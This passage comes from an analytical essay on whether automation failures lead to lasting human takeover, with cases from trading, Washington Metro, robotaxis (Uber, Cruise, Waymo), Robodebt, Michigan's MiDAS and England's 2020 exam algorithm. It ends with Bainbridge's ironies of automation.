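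People have also kept a larger share of some kinds of trading than others. Programs accounted for 77% of simple purchases and sales of the E-Mini S&P 500 but only 32% of "spread" trades, which involve two or more related contracts at once. This probably has more to do with the nature of the work than with safety concerns, because spread prices move less and speed matters less.

A separate CFTC staff study examined orders in 30 futures contracts from January 2013 to December 2018. The CFTC (2019) reported that the percentage of orders placed automatically had risen in every commodity futures market, but the volatility of end-of-day prices had not. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* cites two figures from the study, 91% for currencies and more than two-thirds for livestock. These are higher than Haynes and Roberts's figures, so the two sets shouldn't be combined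 into one trend.

All this evidence begins in late 2012, after both failures, so it can't show whether firms briefly returned to manual trading in the summer of 2010, or how fast automation would have grown without the failures. It does make a lasting return to manual trading in futures very unlikely. The closures of trading pits also suggest there was no such return. Intercontinental Exchange, the second-largest US futures exchange operator, closed its last options pits in October 2012, two months after Knight's losses, and CME announced plans in February 2015 to close nearly all its futures pits.

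Figures for shares are much poorer. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and 24–43% in Europe, but gave neither a date nor a method for the estimate. High-frequency trading is also only part of automated trading, which includes slower programs such as those that spread a pension fund's large purchase over a day. The automated share of US stock trading is therefore probably well above half, but these figures can't show how it has changed since 2010.

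The newest figures come from a survey by the consultancy Coalition Greenwich, which found that institutional investors' trading desks were sending nearly 40% of their business through algorithms going into 2026 and expected that share to grow. The share measures how investors hand over their orders, so it can't be compared directly with the higher futures figures. A broker who takes an order by phone may well use an algorithm to carry it out. The survey also found that 36% of desks used "algo wheels", software that decides which broker's algorithm gets each order, up four percentage points in a year. So these desks are also automating the choice of algorithm, one of the jobs people had kept.

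Cocksedge, in *Beyond the Data*, describes a 2025 survey of hedge funds in which about 63% said they used algorithms for more than half of their trading. Funds that answer such a survey may be keener on algorithms than most. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025) reported that exchange data from India, which avoid that problem, showed machines dominating every segment of the National Stock Exchange. No comparable official series seems to exist for US shares, but none of the recent evidence suggests that people's share of trading is growing again.

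### Nine weeks without a trading floor

Human traders may have remained useful even as automation grew. The pandemic was an unusually good test of this, because it removed traders from the NYSE floor for reasons unrelated to how well they traded. The exchange's owner closed the floor after several employees tested positive for COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Trading became fully electronic on 23 March 2020, and the floor partly reopened on 26 May.

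In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared how trading in NYSE shares and in a control group of other shares changed when the floor closed. They needed the control group because the pandemic was disrupting markets that month, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed its effects with those of the closure. Relative to the control group, the gap between buying and selling prices for NYSE shares widened, and their prices strayed further from the researchers' estimate of what the shares were worth.

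These pricing errors increased by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. The percentage applies to the error rather than the share price, so a 10-cent error would become at most 10.6 cents. The effect is small for any one trade but could add up to a lot of money across the exchange. Roesch gave two reasons for the increase. Traders on the floor pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and clients can let a broker use some judgement on their behalf. The floor reopened in two partial stages under different conditions, which helped the researchers examine the first explanation.

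*Vestigial Tails?* (2021), another study of the same closure, found a drawback to having people on the floor. It looked at the auction that sets each share's closing price. The NYSE let floor brokers submit orders later than anyone else, while its rival Nasdaq gave no one that privilege. Price changes in the NYSE's auction were more likely to reverse afterwards than those in Nasdaq's, a sign that last-minute orders had pushed prices away from their proper level. The problem was worse when there were large late imbalances, particularly in shares for which floor brokers charged relatively high fees. Evidence from the closure supported the view that the brokers' late orders were responsible.

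The two findings are compatible. Brokers may improve prices during the day by sharing information and using judgement, and worsen them at the close because the exchange gives them a privilege that its other customers lack. That privilege comes from a rule the NYSE could change without removing the brokers. *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (Lincoln Daily News, 2020) reports the exchange's own research, which found that the floor narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially at the close, and saved investors millions of dollars a day. But the NYSE had a clear interest in that result, because it was the only US exchange still running a floor for shares and used the floor to distinguish itself from competitors.

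Brogaard and colleagues provide good evidence that people can still improve a market in which algorithms do most of the trading. But the floor traders' return in 2020 did not reverse automation. They had worked on the floor before the flash crash and stayed after it, and they left because of COVID-19 rather than a software failure. Investors did not seem to miss them much, since the NYSE lost no significant market share during the closure. An exchange therefore has little commercial reason to pay for a floor, even if prices are slightly better with one.

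## When trains and cars went back to human drivers, how long did it last?

Unlike New York's floor traders, train operators in Washington took over from a machine because of an accident. After a fatal crash on their automated railway, they drove by hand for fifteen and a half years. Robotaxi companies have also put people back behind the wheel after accidents, but so far only for months at a time or until the company gave up.

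### The Fort Totten collision

Computers drove Washington's Metro trains from the system's opening in 1976, while an operator in the front cab supervised. Just before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Red Line train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

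Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through a stretch of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels and axles short the circuit, so when the signal doesn't arrive, the control system registers a train. Near Fort Totten, faulty circuit modules produced a stray signal that reached the receiver even with a train on the track, and the system registered the track as empty. Vantuono (2025), in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, quotes the investigators' finding that the system was still commanding the second train to travel at 55 mph when it struck the first.

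The NTSB blamed the modules and Metro's failure to check them. After near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, Metro had a better circuit test but did not use it across the system. The test would have identified the faulty circuit before the crash.

The failure was in the part of the control system that detects trains and keeps them apart. Neither cause involved automatic train operation, the part that starts, accelerates and brakes the train. It followed the speed command it received.

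After the Fort Totten crash, Metro switched off automatic driving. Operators now worked the accelerator and brake, but their speed commands still came from the same track circuits. The change made some sense as a precaution, because driving by hand requires an operator to keep looking ahead, and people tend to watch less closely when a machine does the work. The operator at Fort Totten did apply the emergency brake, but too late, and nobody can know whether she would have braked sooner if she had been driving by hand.

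### Why the pause lasted so long

D.C. Metro planned several times to restore automatic driving. The dates below come from METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014) and Reason's *After 12 Years of False Starts, D.C. Metro Once Again Plots Return*.

| Plan | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Six or so off-peak Red Line trains a day from October; the whole line by March 2015 | Metro shelved it after a deadly track fire in 2015 exposed more urgent problems |
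| Plans up to 2017 | No firm date | Metro dropped them because of maintenance problems |
| 2018 | Return by 2019 | Fell through |
| Final plan | Red Line tests from September 2023; all lines by March 2024 | Red Line in December 2024; all lines in June 2025 |

The crash probably explains only about the first five years of the delay. In that time Metro spent $106 million replacing 1,700 track circuits, and by September 2014 its general manager considered the Red Line ready. The next ten years of delay had more to do with the fire, poor maintenance and a new regulator.

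That regulator was the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia created in 2017. In August 2021 it found that staff working on the return of automatic trains were not following safety protocols. A year later it issued an order about the rooms that house train control equipment. It also selected the project for in-depth review, so Metro could not restart automatic driving without the commission's agreement.

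Restoring automatic driving also meant letting trains go faster, according to the WMSC's annual report (2025). Metro had designed the system for 75 mph but lowered the limit to 59 mph after a train overran Shady Grove station in 1986. It enforced the lower limit with equipment called automatic train supervision. This equipment was not fail-safe, so a fault could leave a train going too fast, and in 1996 an operator died in a collision at the same station. The NTSB recommended that Metro permanently stop regulating speed this way, and the WMSC would not accept the practice either. Metro chose to return to the original speeds, which the fail-safe protection system could enforce.

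Waiting was also cheap for Metro, because it would have paid operators to be in the cab even if the trains had driven themselves. Manual driving made trips some minutes longer and stops jerkier, but it didn't require Metro to hire a driver for every train. If Metro had been running trains with no staff aboard, fifteen years of manual driving would have meant fifteen years of extra wages, and the pressure to return to automatic driving would have been much stronger.

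The pause that began in 2009 also applied to the Silver Line, which opened in 2014 with operators driving. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the line's trains ran automatically for the first time in June 2025.

Metro's operators were still driving its trains in 2019, ten years after the crash, which is about half of an operator's career. An observer at the time could reasonably have called this a reversal, but there was already evidence that it was a pause, because Metro kept making plans to restore automatic driving and never decided that people should drive permanently.

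### Faster trips and missed platforms

The WMSC agreed to automatic driving on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and Metro began it six days later. The Green and Yellow lines followed on 23 May 2025. The Blue, Orange and Silver lines followed on 15 June, completing what WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) called the first full return since 2009. (WMATA is the transit authority that runs Metro.)

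The time savings were largest on the Red Line, where an end-to-end trip became eight minutes shorter. Metro expected to save about three minutes on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and one or two on the others. Part of the saving came from the higher speed limits, so not all of it can be credited to automatic driving. Metro also reported that no train had passed a red signal under automatic control since December. WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines* quoted Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, as saying that automatic driving was also cheaper.

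By 15 March 2025, Red Line trains under automatic control had overrun stations 199 times, missing their stopping point on the platform and failing to serve the station as intended. Overruns averaged four a day in the first ten days and about two a day after that, which was still more than when operators drove. Metro could not find the cause at some locations.

In April the WMSC warned that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". A month later it approved the system for the Green and Yellow lines, which had 25 overruns in their first ten days using it, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive*. That is 37% fewer than on the Red Line, but the comparison does not adjust for the number of stops. Paul Smith, a WMSC engineer, credited lessons from the Red Line, including better control of human error. Some operators had pressed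 a button that cancels the automatic station stop, which could cause an overrun. Smith also called the 1960s technology antiquated.

The WMSC approved the last three lines on six conditions, one of which was that Metro keep analysing and reducing overruns. In August 2025, technicians lowered the speed at which trains could approach one platform at Arlington Cemetery station, according to the WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025).

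Operators remain in the cab and drive by hand in bad weather, when workers are on the track, and when trains in both directions share one track. They have therefore lost the routine driving again but still handle the difficult conditions, for which they now get less practice. Metro's rules also give them the final say over switching to manual when they consider it safer. The WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) describes inspectors checking how operators follow the rules by playing back an hour of radio traffic from a day when trains were sharing a track.

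### Uber's safety driver

Unlike Metro's operators, who had supervised a system that had carried passengers for 33 years, safety drivers in self-driving cars supervise a system that engineers are still developing. They must take over when the car makes a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road.

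The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it could not predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

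These choices meant that only the safety driver could realistically stop the car in time. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators also blamed Uber's safety controls. The system depended on constant human attention, but a few months earlier the company had cut its crews from two people to one, removing the colleague most likely to notice when the driver's attention lapsed. Cameras pointed at the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber also had no adequate way to counter the inattention that develops when a person watches a machine that usually works.

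Uber stopped its self-driving tests after the crash. Nine months later, in December 2018, it resumed them on public roads in Pittsburgh, at low speeds and with two employees in each car. Restoring the second employee was a partial return to human operators, but it lasted only as long as Uber kept developing self-driving cars. In December 2020, the company agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

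### Cruise closed and Waymo grew

By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a person who knew that someone was under the car would not have done it.

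The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash, and the loss of trust may have harmed the company as much as the crash did.

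In April 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix with people at the wheel. The next month its software was driving again, with safety drivers supervising. Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without safety drivers. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

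Uber and Cruise both put people back in their cars, and both stopped developing robotaxis before taking those people out again. A robotaxi with a safety driver has the labour costs of a taxi plus the cost of the technology, so its owner loses money for as long as the driver stays. Metro could wait fifteen years because its operators cost the same whether the trains ran automatically or manually. A robotaxi company has to remove the driver again fairly soon or find someone willing to cover the losses.

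Neither closure stopped the industry from removing drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept carrying passengers without drivers in San Francisco throughout Cruise's suspension, under the same regulator. Cruise's closure then removed one of Waymo's main rivals. By its own count, Waymo was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, and it now gives more than half a million. Uber, which sold its own self-driving unit, offers Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

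### Waymo's two freeway suspensions

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since. It first suspended them in May 2026, after several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones" and that he "felt utterly helpless". The car carried only passengers, who were not responsible for driving it.

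Waymo stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. Its remedy was a software update. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the cars were returning, after a pause of a little over two months.

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video of this encounter had spread widely before the state's response became public.

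The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, according to its statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Some reports from that week make the ban appear to have begun on 17 November, when the order became public. The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. A department spokesman confirmed these reasons in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

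Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The DMV has not said how long this might take. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order does not apply. It pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with more than a dozen incursions in its own recall report and three cars in one closure five months later.

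The three cars also show how software errors differ from human ones. A careless driver usually takes only one car into a closed lane, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody corrects the software or blocks the road.

The order restricted two permits, one for passenger service and one for testing without a driver. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. People have therefore regained a job and some authority on those tests. Passengers who would have taken the freeway now ride in driverless cars on surface streets, and their trips are probably longer.

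### Business on the surface streets

Waymo always did most of its business off freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Other reports list 14 or 15 areas, presumably using different boundaries.

Waymo continued to expand between the two suspensions. In mid-August California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, approved a larger territory that included Sacramento and San Diego. On 2 September Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

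The commission's ride data show how much the first freeway pause cost Waymo in its home state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated these weekly averages:

| 2026 | Freeway service in California | Driverless rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| April | Running | 330,400 |
| June | Suspended | about 315,000 |
| July and August | Suspended until the end of July, then returning gradually | about 288,000 |
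| September | Running | about 357,000 |

The dip was modest, and September was Waymo's busiest month in California up to then. Summer demand may explain part of the fall, and a growing service area part of the rise, so the difference between August and September may overstate the effect of freeway service. The data end before November, so they can't show the effect of the second suspension.

People also assist these rides remotely. Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grew with the driving. Hubbard also found that nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard, so some of this human work supports empty cars. Cruise had remote staff too. Driverless cars created this job, rather than an accident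 restoring it, and the software still does the routine driving.

In April 2026, three weeks before the first freeway incidents, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stronger safety requirements and enforcement. The same rules opened the state to larger driverless vehicles for freight and public transport. The November order restricts where one company's cars may drive without a person, but leaves the April rules in place.

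### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's best argument for keeping people out of the driver's seat is its safety record. Over more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. The reduction is 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% for crashes injuring pedestrians. In California's data, which count even the slightest contact, Waymo reported 201 collisions between July and September, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although its cars drove 18% more miles.

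These differences are large enough that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not erase them. But Waymo made the comparison itself and would benefit from a favorable result. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so miles from earlier years may be weak evidence about the cars on the road now. The evidence on deaths alone is also limited. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

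Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers is too low a standard, because people expect robots to be better than they are and a company that wants to expand will have to be "magnitudes safer". An 82% reduction is between five and six times safer, which is less than the tenfold improvement that phrase implies if taken literally. He may well be right about public opinion, but the standard seems too strict for regulators, since keeping a car off the road until it is ten times safer than a person would leave people doing the more dangerous driving in the meantime.

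The safety record is also a poor measure of the behaviour that led to the ban. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, however close it came to the workers. Most of Waymo's miles have probably been on surface streets, so the average could hide a weakness specific to freeways. A fairer test would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed freeway lanes, per mile driven on freeways. Human drivers do it too, and crashes in US work zones kill hundreds of people a year. The DMV issued its order because Waymo had said in July that it had fixed the problem, and in November three of its cars drove into another closure. It did not base the order on a comparison with human drivers.

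## Has a failure ever ended the automation for good?

Washington's trains went back to automatic control after fifteen and a half years with human drivers, so even that long return was a pause. Three government systems are better candidates for a permanent end. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe, Michigan's MiDAS software accused unemployed people of fraud, and in 2020 an algorithm set school exam grades in England. Governments abandoned all three practices and have not brought them back, but only Michigan passed a law requiring a person to make the decision.

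### Robodebt's averages

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records that Robodebt used often gave only a total for the whole year. From July 2015 the scheme spread those totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had declared. For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights), lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her $26,000 over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

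Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch like this as a reason to investigate, often by getting pay records from the employer. Robodebt cut most of that work and left recipients to disprove debts dating as far back as 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in its July 2023 report that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Officials had reason to suspect this from the start. According to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, one department warned another in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, and the commission found that the cabinet proposal was misleading.

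People had the power to overrule the system throughout. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a review tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme carried on until 2019. Each ruling applied to only one person's debt, so the department could keep sending notices to others. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone only in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court test case that it then conceded. By that time it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The royal commission's explanation of the scheme came more than three and a half years later, so it played no part in ending it.

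The commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. In its response, the Australian Government promised to ensure that "humans are put back at the centre of human services". Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews's *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, but the government was unlikely to support it because it was still working on its own.

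*No more Robodebt*, in The Medical Republic, reports that automated decisions are spreading across aged care and disability services. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), people who challenge some of these decisions can at best have the case sent back for the system to decide again. If that is right, they have less recourse than Robodebt's victims, who could at least ask a tribunal to reject the debt.

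Robodebt's failure therefore ended a method of calculation. The government now needs better evidence than an average before it demands money. That is a real protection, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in October 2013. A consultancy had recommended automation partly to take this judgement away from employees, because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which employees considered too harsh on claimants.

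The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS determined fraud. The software compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. It classified anyone who failed to reply within 10 days, or 14 by post, as having committed intentional fraud.

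Those who did reply could still be found to have committed fraud, even if they denied any intent. One question asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and choosing "I needed the money" led to a fraud finding. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was billed $7,095 for benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

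Many accounts of MiDAS, including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), give an error rate of 93%. That figure covers only the first batch of cases that the state rechecked. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), 20,965 of the 22,427 findings reviewed were wrong, and the system had flagged 53,633. Michigan's unemployment agency published interim figures for a different group in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final ones in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

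| Cases covered | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, rechecked by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Flagged by computer with some staff involvement, rechecked by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review: both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

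The final review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through appeals. Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers overturned every finding that was based on a missing reply. In the interim group, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages, and reviewers withdrew those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. The reversal rates are best read as the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not support, which is a serious failure when the penalty is four times the debt.

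It is less clear how often MiDAS acted entirely alone. The final review classed 64% of its cases as originally resolved by computer, but the agency estimated in litigation that only about 14.8% of findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The two figures probably use different definitions, since a clerk who only recorded that a questionnaire had not come back could count as human involvement. Staff who made the fraud decision themselves used the same decision rules as the software, which may help explain why 44% of findings involving an investigator were also overturned.

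### Michigan gives the decision back

In August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued, Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud decisions, though no court had ordered it to. Two months later, the U.S. Department of Labor told every state in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) that agency staff, not automated systems, must make fraud findings, because these require judgements about credibility and intent. The department presented the guidance, which has no expiry date, as a reminder of existing federal law, so Michigan's failure probably led it to spell out a duty that states already had.

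The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) then barred the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits, and required weekly wage information before the agency could find fraud over unreported earnings. These provisions fixed the method, as Australia did. The law also gave the decision back to a person by requiring an employee or agent of the agency to examine the facts and "independently determine" that a violation was intentional. The word "independently" matters because staff had previously followed the software's own rules.

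A federal settlement in February 2017 confirmed the new practice, and the agency began refunding $20.8 million. Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. One of the plaintiffs, Grant Bauserman, had received a demand for $19,910, and the state had seized his tax refund before conceding that he owed nothing. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement three months after the ruling, and Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people shared it. They were about 6% of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency had reviewed. The share was small partly because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015.

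Claimants had less success in the federal courts. The district court refused to let those in a second lawsuit sue as a group, and Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

The agency kept human decisions on fraud through the pandemic, even though it paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters and so had an obvious excuse to let software accuse people again. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's report on an audit covering January 2020 to December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after a manual review. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. Software therefore still closed many cases, but this is much less dangerous to claimants than letting it find them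 guilty of fraud.

On 9 November 2026 the state replaced MiDAS with a system called MiUI. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) describes a plan to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. The state also says MiUI will link to other databases to identify fraudulent claims. Automation has therefore grown around the fraud decision. But people regained the authority to make that decision, which software had taken, and appear to hold it eleven years later, so this case is a reversal.

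### Four days in August

England's exam algorithm lasted much less time. The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of COVID-19, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. In July Ofqual (2020) told schools that its statistical model was the "critical tool" for maintaining standards.

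*The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from the exam board Pearson, sets out the model's steps. The model took a school's results in a subject from 2017 to 2019 and adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. This produced a predicted set of grades for the school, which the model then assigned to students in rank order. If it predicted two A*s, five As, eight Bs, four Cs and one U (a fail) for a history class of 20, the third-ranked student would get an A however brilliant she was, and the last would fail even if the teacher expected a C. In very small classes the model relied on the teachers' grades instead.

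A-level students got their results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Critics said the model put poorer students at a disadvantage, but Ofqual's *Annex Q* reported similar adjustments across social groups. Better-off students lost slightly more at the top grades, and poorer students lost slightly more at the lower ones. Even if the model treated social groups fairly, a student could reasonably object that her grade depended on how other people at her school had done.

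On 17 August, six days after Scotland dropped a similar system, the government gave in and replaced the calculated grades with teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) notes, however, that students kept the calculated grade if it was higher. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, so Ofqual had been right that teachers alone would not hold standards steady.

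Teachers set the grades again in 2021, and exams returned in 2022. Nobody has revived the algorithm, but that is only weak evidence that its failure ended the automation. The algorithm temporarily replaced exams that examiners had always marked, and it would probably have disappeared after one summer even if every grade had been perfect.

### What the three cases had in common

| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | Exam grades |
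|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to decide individually | Yes, on income for each fortnight | Yes, on each person's intent | Disputed; no court ruled |
| Identifiable victims | More than 400,000 people with debts | Tens of thousands accused of fraud | Every student marked down |
| Courts | Government conceded a test case | Agency settled | Students threatened to sue |
| Human alternative | Checking pay records | Trained investigators | Teachers' grades, already collected |
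| Competitor ready to take over | None | None | None |
| Time until it ended | Over four years | 22 months | Four days |

Having a human alternative ready seems to explain much of the difference in speed. Ofqual already had a teacher's grade for every student, so the government could switch to those grades in a weekend. How easily victims could find each other probably mattered too. Students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected, while a person with a Robodebt notice had little way of knowing that thousands of others had false debts too.

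Courts mattered mainly because governments expected to lose their cases. All three governments backed down before a judge had ruled against the system as a whole. An airline passenger or an investor can also sue after a failure, but usually for money. A court that finds a benefit decision unlawful can cancel it and cast doubt on every other decision made the same way.

The lack of a competitor can't by itself explain why Michigan's change has lasted. Washington's Metro had no competitor either, and it had a trained operator in every cab, yet it returned to automation. No law required a person to drive the trains. Metro had to satisfy its regulator that automatic driving was safe, and Europe's aviation regulator likewise wants proof that one pilot is as safe as two. Better machines can eventually meet that kind of standard, but where a rule requires an employee to decide, automation can't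 return unless somebody changes the rule, however good the software is. Michigan's legal duty is therefore the most plausible explanation.

Three cases can't establish this, especially since they were chosen because the automation ended. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the three cases cover at most three of them. The exam algorithm was temporary, and Robodebt's end did not clearly give decisions to people, so the argument for a lasting return of human authority depends heavily on Michigan. Australia is also a counterexample. Automated decisions are spreading there even though its welfare departments still have no competitors, their claimants are just as identifiable, and its courts have the same powers as in 2019. A better test would take every benefit system that a court or regulator had found unlawful, including obscure ones, and check who was making the decisions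 five years later.

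## Do people put back after a failure catch the next one?

Michigan law now requires an employee to decide whether someone committed benefit fraud, but that employee may still miss the software's errors. Before that requirement, investigators handled many of the cases started by the software, MiDAS, using its decision rules, and the state later overturned 44% of their fraud findings. People who have regained part of their role in aviation and trading could also miss the next error, even if they have the final say.

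### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

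Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only monitored the plant for years may have become a novice again. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when the plant is behaving strangely. He may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

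Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it. Those of 1983 had mostly learned by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, whereas the captain of flight 447 returned from his rest less than three minutes before impact.

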